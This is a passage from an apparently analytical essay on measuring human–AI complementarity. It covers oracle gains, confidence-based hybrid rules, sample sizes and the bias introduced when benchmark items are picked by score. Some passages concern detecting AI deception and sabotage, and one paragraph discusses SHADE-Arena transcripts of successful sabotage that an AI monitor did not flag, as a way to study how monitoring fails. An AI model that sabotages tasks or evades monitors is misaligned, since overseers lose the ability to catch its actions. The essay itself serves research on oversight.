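| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | Both right (B) | Opportunity (Ω) |
| People wrong | Risk (R) | Both wrong (W) |

The warfarin question, which the model got right and the committee got wrong, is a risk item. The AI's accuracy is B + R and the people's accuracy is B + Ω. Subtracting one from the other removes B, so the AI advantage Δ is

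Δ = R − Ω

Let D be the share of items on which exactly one side is right, so that D = R + Ω. (If both sides give wrong answers, the item counts as "both wrong" even when the answers differ.) Then

Ω = (D − Δ) / 2 and R = (D + Δ) / 2

An oracle is right whenever either side is, so it scores B + R + Ω. This is Ω more than the AI scores and R more than the people score. Complementarity requires beating the better of the two, so Shi and colleagues define the oracle's gain as the smaller of these numbers, min(Ω, R). When the AI is ahead, Ω is the smaller, so the gain is Ω.

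Suppose that exactly one side is right on 30% of the items:

| AI advantage (Δ), points | Only the AI right (R) | Only the people right (Ω) | Oracle's gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 20 | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 0 |

The two sides divide these items between them, so if the AI gets more of them, the people get fewer and can correct fewer of the AI's errors. Likewise, if the people have a large lead, the AI can correct fewer of theirs. On FACTS Search, the committees in Shi and colleagues' study scored 80.4% and the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 7.9%. An oracle choosing between them would have scored 81.7%, only 1.3 points more than the committees alone.

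All this assumes that D stays the same, which it need not. Take a set on which the AI scores 70% and people 60%, with R at 20% and Ω at 10%. The AI's lead could grow from 10 to 15 points in several ways:

- The AI learns to answer some items that both sides used to miss. R rises to 25% and Ω stays at 10%.
- The AI learns to answer some items that only the people used to get right. Ω falls to 5%.
- The researchers take away the participants' web browsers, and people start to miss items that both sides used to get right. R rises to 25% and Ω stays at 10%.

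The oracle's gain shrinks only in the second case, so a wider lead doesn't always reduce the maximum possible gain. In the other two cases, though, it adds risk items, which makes the opportunities harder to pick out.

### Two benchmarks with almost the same ceiling

The two benchmarks of 2026 give these results, with GPT-5-mini as the AI in the first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second:

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
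|---|---|---|
| Items | 952 | 3,957 |
| AI, % correct | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| Committee, % correct | 49.9 | 62.5 |
| AI advantage (Δ), points | 19.0 | 2.8 |
| Only the people right (Ω), % | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| Only the AI right (R), % | 27.9 | 15.5 |
| Exactly one side right (D), % | 36.8 | 28.2 |
| Both wrong, % | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| Oracle, % correct | 77.8 | 78.0 |

Xu and colleagues do not say which set of items their 8.9% is a share of, but their counts for individual datasets are consistent with the 952 scored items, which the two accuracy figures also cover. That would be about 85 items.

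The oracles score almost the same, but the oracle gains 12.7 points over the AI in Xu and colleagues' later study and 8.9 points in Shi and colleagues' earlier one. This gap would have been larger if people and AI had not differed more often in the earlier study. With the earlier study's D of 36.8% and its own lead of 2.8 points, Xu and colleagues' set would have had an opportunity of 17.0%. With the later study's D of 28.2% and its own lead of 19 points, Shi and colleagues' set would have had an opportunity of 4.6%.

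These figures are arithmetic and don't predict what would happen if someone changed the lead. The two studies used different models, tasks, answer formats, participants and instructions, and any of these could have changed the opportunity. Comparing datasets within the later study at least keeps the model and the recruitment method the same. The next table gives rounded results for Sonnet on the test items:

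| Dataset | AI advantage, points | Ω, % | R, % | Oracle's gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware | 47 | 7 | 53 | 7 |
| BBEH-Safety | 9 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| SHADE-Arena | 8 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Attune | 7 | 17 | 24 | 17 |
| CulturalBench | 2 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| FACTS Search | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Liar's Bench | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| SafeAgentBench | −6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Sonnet had its biggest lead on Diff-Aware, which also had the smallest opportunity, at 7%, though that is only 4 of 58 items. On SafeAgentBench the people were ahead, so the limit there is how often Sonnet could correct them. Among the other six datasets, Sonnet's lead is a poor guide to the oracle's gain, which was larger on SHADE-Arena, where Sonnet led by 8 points, than on CulturalBench, where it led by 2.

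### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The gain also depends on whether both sides fail on the same items. Shi and colleagues measure this by the covariance of their errors, which is the share of items that both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

C = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(people wrong) × Pr(AI wrong)

The opportunity is then

Ω = Pr(people right) × Pr(AI wrong) − C

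If errors had been unrelated, the opportunity in Xu and colleagues' set would have been 0.499 × 0.311, or 15.5%. It was 8.9%, so shared errors reduced it by 6.6 points. In Shi and colleagues' set, they reduced it by 9.0 points, from 21.7% to 12.7%. Part of this overlap in errors comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. The AI and the lay people both do badly on Humanity's Last Exam and well on Hidden Agenda, so their errors coincide more often across the whole set than within a typical dataset.

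On SHADE-Arena, Xu and colleagues found that exactly one side was right on about 60% of the transcripts. That implies an opportunity of about 22%, compared with 18% if the errors had been unrelated. They see this as a great opportunity for complementarity, but two sides with no skill can produce such a result on yes-or-no questions. If one side called every transcript suspicious and the other called every transcript innocent, exactly one would be right each time and the oracle would score 100%. Two people answering by coin toss would have an opportunity of 25%, which no real selector could use.

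This could also affect Shi and colleagues' results. Questions in Attune and Liar's Bench have two possible answers, and neither the committees nor Sonnet did much better than chance on them. The two datasets supply about a third of the opportunity in the test items. Some of that opportunity is certainly real. On transcripts about insider trading in Liar's Bench, Sonnet wrongly judged 31 honest messages to be deceptive that people judged correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. But an oracle's score doesn't distinguish a pattern like this from lucky guesses.

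*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed theory of how accuracy and shared errors interact. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two programs, or one of each. The scores of a person and a program correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs.

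In their theory, the accuracy of a mixed pair increases with a quantity r:

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

Here h and m are the strengths of the human's and the machine's signals (how clearly each separates the right label from the wrong ones), σ is the noise in the signals, and ρ is the correlation between them. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs (a person and a program) with pairs of two people or two programs across 320 combinations of programs, training and distortion. The mixed pair was best only within a "relatively narrow band" of differences in accuracy. With the correlations they used for their predictions (0.33 for a mixed pair and 0.71 for two programs), the formula implies that a person is a more useful partner for a program than a second program only if the person's signal is at least 72% as strong as the program's. If the person's and the program's signals were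 uncorrelated, 41% would be enough.

Steyvers and colleagues therefore use a different test from the studies of hybridisation. They ask whether a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, whereas complementarity here means beating the better partner working alone. By their formula, an ideal mixed pair never does worse than its better member, because it can give the weaker one as little weight as its accuracy warrants. The narrow band shows when adding a person is better than adding another machine.

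Shi and colleagues' results fit this. People were less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On the test items, an oracle choosing between Sonnet's answers and the committees' would score 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for an oracle choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's.

### Finding the items that people should answer

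A real selector has no answer key. It has to decide which items to give to people from clues such as the AI's confidence, and Shi and colleagues give a simple formula for the result:

hybrid accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity items given to people − risk items given to people

Items that both sides got right or both got wrong make no difference, so the hybrid beats the AI only if the selector gives people more opportunity items than risk items. Xu and colleagues' set had 3.1 risk items for every opportunity item, so choosing items at random would lose far more correct answers than it gained. To break even, the selector had to be more than three times as likely to pick any given opportunity item as any given risk item. Shi and colleagues' set had only 1.2 risk items for every opportunity item.

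Xu and colleagues tried several rules for combining the AI's answers with the committee's. The simplest switched to the committee's answer when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. Another also required the committee's confidence to be above its own threshold before switching, and a third required the committee to be more confident than the AI. The best hybrids got 69.3% right, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. This was a net gain of four items, three of them from FACTS Search. An oracle would have gained 85.

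Jain and colleagues did better with the simplest rule, gaining 1.6 points. Their hybrid beat the AI over a range of thresholds, not just at the 0.62 they chose. Splitting their 1,918 sentences at that threshold shows why:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI, % correct | Human vote, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92 | 82 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5 | 71.3 |

The AI was 32 points less accurate on the sentences where it had low confidence than on the rest, while people were only 11 points less accurate. People therefore led by 10.8 points on these sentences, even though the AI led by 7 points overall. These sentences made up 14.6% of the set, so using people's answers for them would raise overall accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone.

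Jain and colleagues give two reasons for their success. The AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning that it roughly matched how often the AI was right, and human accuracy fell more slowly than the AI's as that confidence dropped. Human accuracy also fell more slowly in Xu and colleagues' study, but there the people started much further behind. On 122 test items where the AI's confidence was low compared with other items from the same dataset, the AI got 37.7% right, 31 points less than on the whole test set, and the committees got 35.2%, 15 points less. The AI's lead shrank from 19 points to 2.5, but it stayed ahead. These items included 19 opportunity items and 22 risk items. Selecting items by low confidence cut the ratio of risk to opportunity from 3.1 to 1.2, but giving all 122 items to people would still have produced three fewer correct answers than leaving them to the AI.

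The kind of task probably matters too. A participant with a search engine can find a source that the AI missed, but a lay person will usually fail a logic puzzle that the AI gets wrong. Among the low-confidence items in Xu and colleagues' set, people answered 45% correctly on FACTS Search, the task most like Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, compared with 30% for the AI. Neither got any of the low-confidence Humanity's Last Exam items right. These comparisons are rough because each dataset contributed only 4 to 46 items.

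On the deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not even help predict which of its answers were wrong. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and all of them scored about 0.5 on these datasets. The deception datasets supplied about a third of all the opportunity items, so the selector had no useful information from confidence on the datasets where people could have helped most.

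Good calibration does not solve this problem. A model that reports 70% confidence on every item and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a selector cannot use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling confidence scores improved their overall calibration but did not reliably make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, so both were informative. Even so, the hybrids averaged 0.3 points below the better single source across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even though Shi and colleagues counted the rule that scored best on the test items for each combination.

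The pooled results look slightly better because they compare each hybrid with one AI throughout. The best simple rule raised Sonnet's accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 68.0%, while an oracle could have raised it by 12 points.

Sonnet's low confidence coincided with a human advantage on some tasks but not others. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers to a question agreed, only people were right on 33 CulturalBench items and only Sonnet was right on 17. On BBEH-Safety, the reasoning dataset, only people were right on 11 such items and only Sonnet on 17. Sonnet also gave the same wrong answer all five times on some questions. One rule missed 39 human corrections on unsafe household tasks in SafeAgentBench for this reason.

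A selector can also go by the subject of a question instead of the AI's confidence. Xu and colleagues had noticed that on FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while those that only the AI got right required linking several facts. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation and the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model, which then decided who should answer each question in the new suite. This hybrid scored about one point lower than the AI alone, averaged over the datasets. It did significantly better on Liar's Bench and significantly worse on CulturalBench, so patterns found on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

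### When people see the AI's output before answering

The oracle is an upper limit for hybridisation, because hybridisation can only choose between answers that already exist. Assistance can produce correct answers that neither side gave alone. Xu and colleagues' low-confidence group included 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that both the AI and the unassisted committees got wrong. Committees that saw the AI's two most likely answers got two of the 11 right.

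Researchers can also combine the two methods. Jain and colleagues gave people the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict, and used those people's answers on the low-confidence sentences. This raised the hybrid's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

In most studies of AI assistance, a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different units, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference in performance divided by the typical spread of scores. A negative g means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

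| Results included | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

By convention, the overall effect is small and the other two are medium-sized. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about hybridisation.

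Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy, 73%, across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, more than either people or the AI alone.

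The pattern does not prove that a lead for the AI causes combinations to fail, because part of it follows from how the comparison works. Suppose that assistance always adds 8 points to people's scores. If people and AI start level, the combination beats both by 8 points. If the AI starts 20 points ahead, the combination scores 12 points below the AI, although people gained just as much from the help. In the meta-analysis, people improved a good deal when the AI was ahead (g = 0.74 compared with people alone), but not enough to match it.

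Nobody randomly assigned tasks to have a strong or a weak AI, so the tasks on which AI leads may also differ from the rest in subject, participants or how easily people can check an answer. Cabrera and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy constant, but hotel reviews and birds differ in more ways than how well people judge them. A more direct test would give similar people the same items with help from either a weaker or a stronger AI.

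In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the meta-analysis, one referee noted that studies tend to focus on tasks that AI can do well. Another suggested looking for features associated with success and then testing them in an experiment. The published paper includes such a search but no experiment.

It could matter whether participants find out the correct answer after each item. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with this kind of feedback. The average g was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the difference was larger, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies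 had varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational too. Still, some of the losses may have occurred because participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study gave them 30 items in one session, with no practice and no feedback.

Average accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally serious. The referee who commented on the choice of tasks argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare but serious errors. For example, among the tasks in Shi and colleagues' household-robot dataset that specified the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Preventing those 48 might be worth a larger number of needless refusals, even if total accuracy fell.

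### How many items it takes to detect a gain

A small gain is hard to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues planned to use 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one in Jain and colleagues' study, but that was probably too few. They used a regression coefficient of 0.413 from the earlier study, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right). Adding 0.413 to the log-odds of an AI with 87.7% accuracy gives 91.5%, a gain of 3.8 points, but the hybrid in the earlier study gained 1.6 points. The coefficient describes the change on a single item of a given difficulty, and the average change is smaller when many items are very easy or very hard. The standard formula for comparing two separate samples gives about 1,350 items to detect a gain of 3.8 points, close to the number they planned.

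They estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance (its power) of detecting an effect as small as the 0.4-point gain they observed. A test with the usual 5% threshold gives a positive result 5% of the time even when there is no effect, so the study could barely distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

The 5.4% figure assumes that the hybrid and the AI answered two separate sets of 952 questions, but they answered the same questions and gave the same answer to most of them. A paired test, which counts only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong, would have had more power, but the difference still would not have been statistically significant. Even if the hybrid had corrected four of the AI's answers and introduced no errors, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

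For a paired test, the number of items needed for 90% power is roughly

n = 10.5 × d / g²

where g is now the hybrid's gain over the AI and d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two is right. If the hybrid corrects two of the AI's answers for every one it spoils, d is three times g, which gives these numbers:

| Gain over the AI, points | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 800 |
| 1.6 | 2,000 |
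| 1 | 3,200 |
| 0.4 | 7,900 |

Shi and colleagues had 3,163 test items, about enough to detect a gain of one point, and some of their pooled gains of 0.9 points were statistically significant. Xu and colleagues estimate that detecting the difference between people and AI takes only 250 items. A study can therefore be large enough to establish that the AI is ahead but much too small to show whether people add anything. If the opportunity is only 3% and a selector captures a tenth of it, the gain is 0.3 points, and detecting that would take over 10,000 items.

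## What goes wrong when items are picked by their scores

An AI that leads on average still ties or loses on many questions. A team that wants only questions the AI answers better could test the AI and lay people on a large pool and keep those that the AI got right and lay people got wrong. The scores on the resulting set would mostly reflect how the questions were selected.

### Choosing by dataset, by score or by feature

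Suppose a team has several question banks, including one with 1,000 questions for pharmacists, and wants items with an AI advantage. It can choose them in three ways:

- *By dataset*: it takes the banks where the AI's average lead is large, then samples questions from them at random.
- *By score*: it gives every question to the AI and a few lay people in a pilot, then keeps questions according to who got them right.
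- *By feature*: it keeps questions of a kind that it can recognise without seeing anyone's answers, such as those about two interacting drugs.

Both 2026 benchmarks mainly selected whole datasets rather than individual items. An average over 100 or more items is fairly stable, so luck seldom determines which datasets are included. In the screening by Shi and colleagues, a model scored 95.8% on a test of spotting backdoors in computer programs, which is far too high for luck on a hard dataset to explain. Luck matters more when a score is close to the cutoff. For example, a model that would get 75% of a whole dataset right has about a one in ten chance of scoring below 70% on a sample of 100 items.

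The AI's confidence also counts as a feature, because researchers can measure it without an answer key. To test assistance, Xu and colleagues used the 10% of each dataset on which GPT-5-mini was least confident (20% for BIG-Bench). Results on those items don't describe the whole benchmark, but anyone can find the low-confidence items in a new set of questions and treat them the same way. Picking out the questions that the AI gets right and people get wrong requires an answer key, which isn't available in real use.

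### Filters that decide the result in advance

The set built by Xu and colleagues shows how much a score filter can change. Scaled to 1,000 items, both sides were right on 410, only the AI on 279, only the committees on 89 and neither on 222. The next table shows what would happen if a team kept only some of these and scored the same answers again:

| Items kept | Number | AI, % correct | Committee, % correct | Oracle's gain, points |
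|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 69 | 50 | 9 |
| AI right, committee wrong | 279 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AI wrong | 311 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Exactly one side right | 368 | 76 | 24 | 24 |

Keeping only the items that the AI got right and the committee got wrong discards all 89 on which people could have corrected the AI. The opportunity Ω (the share of items that only the people get right) is then zero, and no combination can beat an AI that is always right. New participants would answer some of these questions correctly, but Ω would stay at zero because the AI's stored answers are all right. Finding no complementarity on this set would therefore provide no evidence about the wider task.

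A filter can also exaggerate the possible gain. If the team kept only the items on which exactly one side was right, perhaps to save money on uninformative questions, the oracle's gain would rise from 9 points to 24, because the team would be dividing the same 89 available corrections by 368 items instead of 1,000.

### Why the gap shrinks with new participants

When a team chooses items because people did badly on them, other people will usually do better on the same items. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it happens because a low score in a small pilot reflects bad luck as well as difficulty. If 30% of lay people can answer a question, all three people in a pilot will still miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%).

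For a worked case, suppose that the success rates of lay people on the 1,000 pharmacists' questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Almost nobody can answer some of the questions, about half of people can answer others, and nearly everyone can answer the easiest. The team asks three people each question. With this spread, the four possible results are equally common. If k of the three people were right, the chance that the next person will be right is (k + 1)/5 on average:

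| Right in the pilot | Questions | Pilot accuracy, % | Accuracy of new people, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 250 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 of 3 | 250 | 33 | 40 |
| 2 of 3 | 250 | 67 | 60 |
| 3 of 3 | 250 | 100 | 80 |

If the team keeps the 500 questions that at most one person got right, accuracy on them is about 17% in the pilot and 30% with new people of the same ability.

If the AI gets 80% right on both the whole bank and the kept questions, its lead over lay people on the kept questions is 63 points in the pilot. With new participants, that lead falls to 50 points, which is the real lead on those questions. On the whole bank, the AI leads by 30 points, because lay people average 50% there. Testing new participants therefore removes the 13 points that came from luck, but not the 20 that came from choosing questions that are hard for lay people.

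Luck matters less in a larger pilot. If the team asked six people and again kept questions that at most a third got right, the pilot accuracy would still be 17%, and new people would score 25%. With 30 people per question, new people would score 19%. The result also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If every question had a success rate of 50%, their pilot scores would differ only by luck. Accuracy on the kept questions would be 25% in the pilot and 50% with new people.

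The AI's score regresses too if its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a team asks a model each question once and keeps only the questions it got right, the model's score on those questions will fall from 100% when the team asks them again. Taking a vote among many responses, as Xu and colleagues did with 20, makes this fall smaller.

### Questions that earlier participants got wrong

The hard subset of QuALITY, the test with long stories, is an example of choosing items by human failure, since it consists of questions that most readers got wrong under a strict time limit. Xu and colleagues gave 300 of these questions to new participants, so the early readers' bad luck did not lower the new scores.

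The AI's 19-point lead over the committees is therefore a fair measure for the hard subset, but it probably overstates the lead on QuALITY as a whole. Questions that hurried readers get wrong probably require careful reading of the entire story, and the new participants also had little time for that. If the creators had kept questions that a language model got wrong, the AI's lead would probably have been smaller. The effect on the overall result is modest, because QuALITY supplies only 180 of the 952 scored items. Halving the AI's lead on QuALITY would reduce its overall lead from 19 points to about 17.

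Human failure also affected the selection of conversations in two of the deception sources, where a conversation counted as deceptive only if the assistant had succeeded with the original participant. The innocent conversations in Web of Lies were random conversations with an honest assistant. For Hidden Agenda, Xu and colleagues kept the opening turns of real conversations and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the next 7 to 12 exchanges without any deception. A person or AI could therefore tell some of the innocent conversations from the deceptive ones by their style, without noticing any manipulation. This would raise scores on Hidden Agenda, and could raise them more for people than for AIs, or the reverse.

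### Questions that one model got wrong

Benchmark builders who want a harder test often remove the questions that a current model answers correctly. This puts that model at a disadvantage in any later comparison, because the filter picks out its particular weaknesses. The accuracies and oracle scores that Shi and colleagues report for their 3,163 test items are enough to work out how large the distortion would be:

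| Items kept | Committee, % correct | Sonnet, % correct | Gemini, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65 | 67 | 65 |
| Only those Sonnet got wrong | 37 | 0 | 24 |
| Only those Gemini got wrong | 38 | 28 | 0 |

Sonnet is two points ahead of Gemini on the full set. Removing the questions that Sonnet answers correctly puts it 24 points behind, and removing those that Gemini answers correctly puts Sonnet 28 points ahead. Either filter also makes the committees look better than both models, partly because the models share many mistakes. Removing the questions that one model answers correctly therefore also removes many that the other would have answered correctly. A team that filtered its questions against one model and then tested people against another would underestimate the second model's lead over people.

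Xu and colleagues mention a possible filter of this kind for SHADE-Arena, in which an AI monitor had already rated each transcript for suspicious behaviour. They ignored these ratings when they chose transcripts, but suggest that future work could look at successful sabotage that the monitor did not find suspicious. Such transcripts would be useful for studying how monitoring fails, but a poor basis for deciding whether people or AI are better monitors, because they would be selected for the AI's likely mistakes and not for people's.

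Filtering for a model's failures also gathers up mislabelled questions, as the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues showed.

### Choices made after seeing the test results

Researchers can introduce the same bias without removing any items, by trying several ways of combining people and AI and reporting the best. Suppose a team tests 20 such rules that are all as good as the AI alone, and chance moves each measured gain up or down by about half a point. If those errors are independent, the best-scoring rule will appear to gain 0.9 points on average. Similar rules tend to have similar errors, which makes the bias smaller.

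Jain and colleagues had no separate set of sentences for choosing their hybrid's confidence threshold, which they describe as a key limitation. Their significance test gave a p-value of 0.012 for the hybrid's gain over the AI, but they ran it as if they had fixed the threshold of 0.62 in advance.

Later ratings of the same sentences suggest that the choice of threshold did little harm. When unassisted committees rated them again in a third round of the study, the hybrid scored 90.3% with the old threshold and would have scored 90.4% with the best threshold for the new ratings. It probably scored higher than its original 89.3% because the participants had more practice.

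This check covers only the human answers, because the sentences and the AI's answers stayed the same. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences with low confidence. With a sample of that size, its accuracy on similar sentences could plausibly be as high as 66%, and only a test on new sentences could show whether it is. If it were, the committees' lead on such sentences would be about 5 points instead of 11, and the hybrid's overall gain would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.6.

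In the same study, Jain and colleagues also had to choose a form of assistance. They tested nine, including a debate between two AI outputs and various combinations of search results, reasoning and verdicts. Only one, which showed search results and selected quotations, clearly improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one doing this well would be roughly one in five.

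Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the form of assistance that had done best among nine conditions, and these produced the hybrid's best score, 91.3%. This follow-up had no unassisted group, so they compared it with unassisted ratings from the first round. When they ran both conditions at the same time in the third round, the hybrid scored 90.5% with assistance and 90.3% without. They think the participants had become good enough not to need the help. That is plausible, since unassisted accuracy had risen, but one would also expect a smaller effect the next time after picking the best of nine conditions.

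The bias can also strengthen a negative result. The 260 hybrid configurations that Shi and colleagues examined averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the team used the test items to pick the best rule for each configuration. The hybrids would have done worse if the team had chosen the rules beforehand.

The comparison is also partly biased against the hybrids, because the "better single source" is chosen by its test score, which may be high by luck. If people and Sonnet were equally good at judging the 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, chance alone would put the higher of their two scores about 2.5 points above their true accuracy. It is unclear whether this bias is larger or smaller than the one in the hybrids' favor. The average of −0.3 is good evidence that the rules did not produce large gains across these datasets, but weak evidence that they did harm.

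Testing many datasets separately also makes chance results more likely. Shi and colleagues tested two versions of a system in which a language model decided who should answer each question. They compared each version with the AI alone on eight datasets, without adjusting for the number of tests. Five of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. After a standard correction for 16 tests, both versions' gains on Liar's Bench and losses on CulturalBench remain significant, but one version's loss on the 58 items of Diff-Aware does not.

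### Whether other questions would give the same result

Even researchers who make every choice in advance test only some of the questions they could have asked. Most studies of human-AI teamwork calculate how much their results might change with different participants, but treat the questions as fixed. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested how much this matters by re-analysing a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

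In that experiment, 1,621 people each worked on one of three tasks. Two were judging whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative, and the third was answering logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Some participants worked alone, and others first saw an AI's answer, its confidence and, in some groups, an explanation. On all three tasks, people with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone.

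Riedl and Weidmann estimated how hard each question was with and without the AI's help. They then repeatedly gave the questions random weights, to simulate versions of the test with different mixes of questions, and recalculated the team's lead each time while keeping the AI's accuracy constant.

| Task | Questions | People with AI, % correct | Better of people and AI alone, % correct | Estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
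|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | 91.2 | 87.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 to 6.6 |
| Beer reviews | 50 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 7.2 |
| LSAT | 20 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 4.2 | −2.1 to 9.9 |

Complementarity therefore generalised to other reviews but not clearly to other LSAT questions. The estimated lead on the LSAT barely changed and is larger than the lead on book reviews, but 20 questions, of which the AI got 7 wrong, are too few to show whether the lead would exist on other questions.

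Recruiting more people would not narrow the interval much. A thousand extra participants would show very precisely how well people do on those 20 questions, but would provide no information about other questions. To halve the interval's width, the researchers would need about 80 questions. Even the interval in the table is probably too narrow for the LSAT in general, because the AI's accuracy could also differ on another set of questions.

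Some of the intervals that Shi and colleagues report account for chance in both the questions and the participants. The interval for individual accuracy on Liar's Bench does this and runs from 39% to 53%. The interval for committee accuracy on the same items accounts for chance only in the questions and runs from 42% to 52%. Individual accuracy averages three separate answers per question, which would normally give a narrower interval than the committee's single vote, so much of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the participants.

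The same reasoning applies to datasets. Averaged over eight datasets, the language model that assigned questions did 1.1 points worse than the AI alone (p = 0.50). Because the datasets are so few and differ so much, the comparison could easily have missed even a true average difference of three points.

### How to choose items without distorting the scores

A team that picks questions by score can remove the effect of luck by testing the chosen questions on different people. If it already has six people's answers to each question, it can do this without recruiting anyone else, by using three answers to choose the questions and the other three to measure accuracy. If the AI's answers vary, the team should also measure its accuracy on new responses. The resulting scores will be fair for the chosen questions, but not for the pool they came from.

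The team needs items that played no part in choosing its thresholds and rules. Xu and colleagues set aside 40% of their items for this. They then reported the best of three rules on the remaining items, but this hardly mattered because the three differed by only 0.1 points.

A random split is not enough if several items come from the same source, because a threshold tuned on one version of a conversation might work unusually well on another. Shi and colleagues therefore kept related items together. They also left CulturalBench and SHADE-Arena out of the fitting, which is a harder test. A confidence threshold fitted on the other six datasets raised accuracy on CulturalBench from Sonnet's 72.8% to 74.1%, a statistically significant gain, but made no difference on SHADE-Arena.

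The team should also write down its selection rule before it sees any scores, in enough detail for someone else to apply it. Xu and colleagues discovered after collecting their data that they had broken ties between the AI's answers inconsistently, which affected 14 items. Correcting this would have changed which items counted as low-confidence and required new human answers, so they reported the original results and disclosed the problem.

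Finally, a team can deliberately include more of the items it is interested in and correct for this afterwards with weights. If it keeps an item with probability π, it counts that item 1/π times:

estimated accuracy = sum of (1/π) over the items answered correctly ÷ sum of (1/π) over all items kept

In the worked case, 500 of the pharmacists' 1,000 questions were each missed by at least two of the three pilot participants. Suppose the team keeps all of these and a random fifth of the other 500. New participants get 30% of the 500 hard questions right and 70% of the 100 easier ones, which makes 220 correct answers out of 600, or 37%. Weighting each easier question by five, because only one in five was kept, gives 150 + 350 = 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, which is the correct figure for the whole bank. The same weights work for the opportunity, the risk and the gain from a hybrid.

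Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few items have a large influence on it. The 600 weighted questions give an estimate about as precise as 333 chosen at random would. The team still gets the detailed look at 500 hard questions that it wanted, and can report both figures.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, the best hybrid's gain over the AI alone was much larger on the low-confidence items than on the whole test set. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, the hybrid scored 41.0% on these items and the AI alone scored 37.7%. This gain of 3.3 points came from four extra correct answers. Low-confidence items make up only 13% of the test set, and the hybrid used the AI's answer on all the others, so the same four answers raised the score on the whole set by only 0.4 points.

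Weighting cannot correct for leaving out items that had no chance of selection. If the team drops every question that the AI got wrong, the selection probability π is zero for those questions, and the team cannot estimate from the rest how often people would have corrected the AI. Keeping even a random tenth of the questions that the AI got wrong would make an estimate possible.

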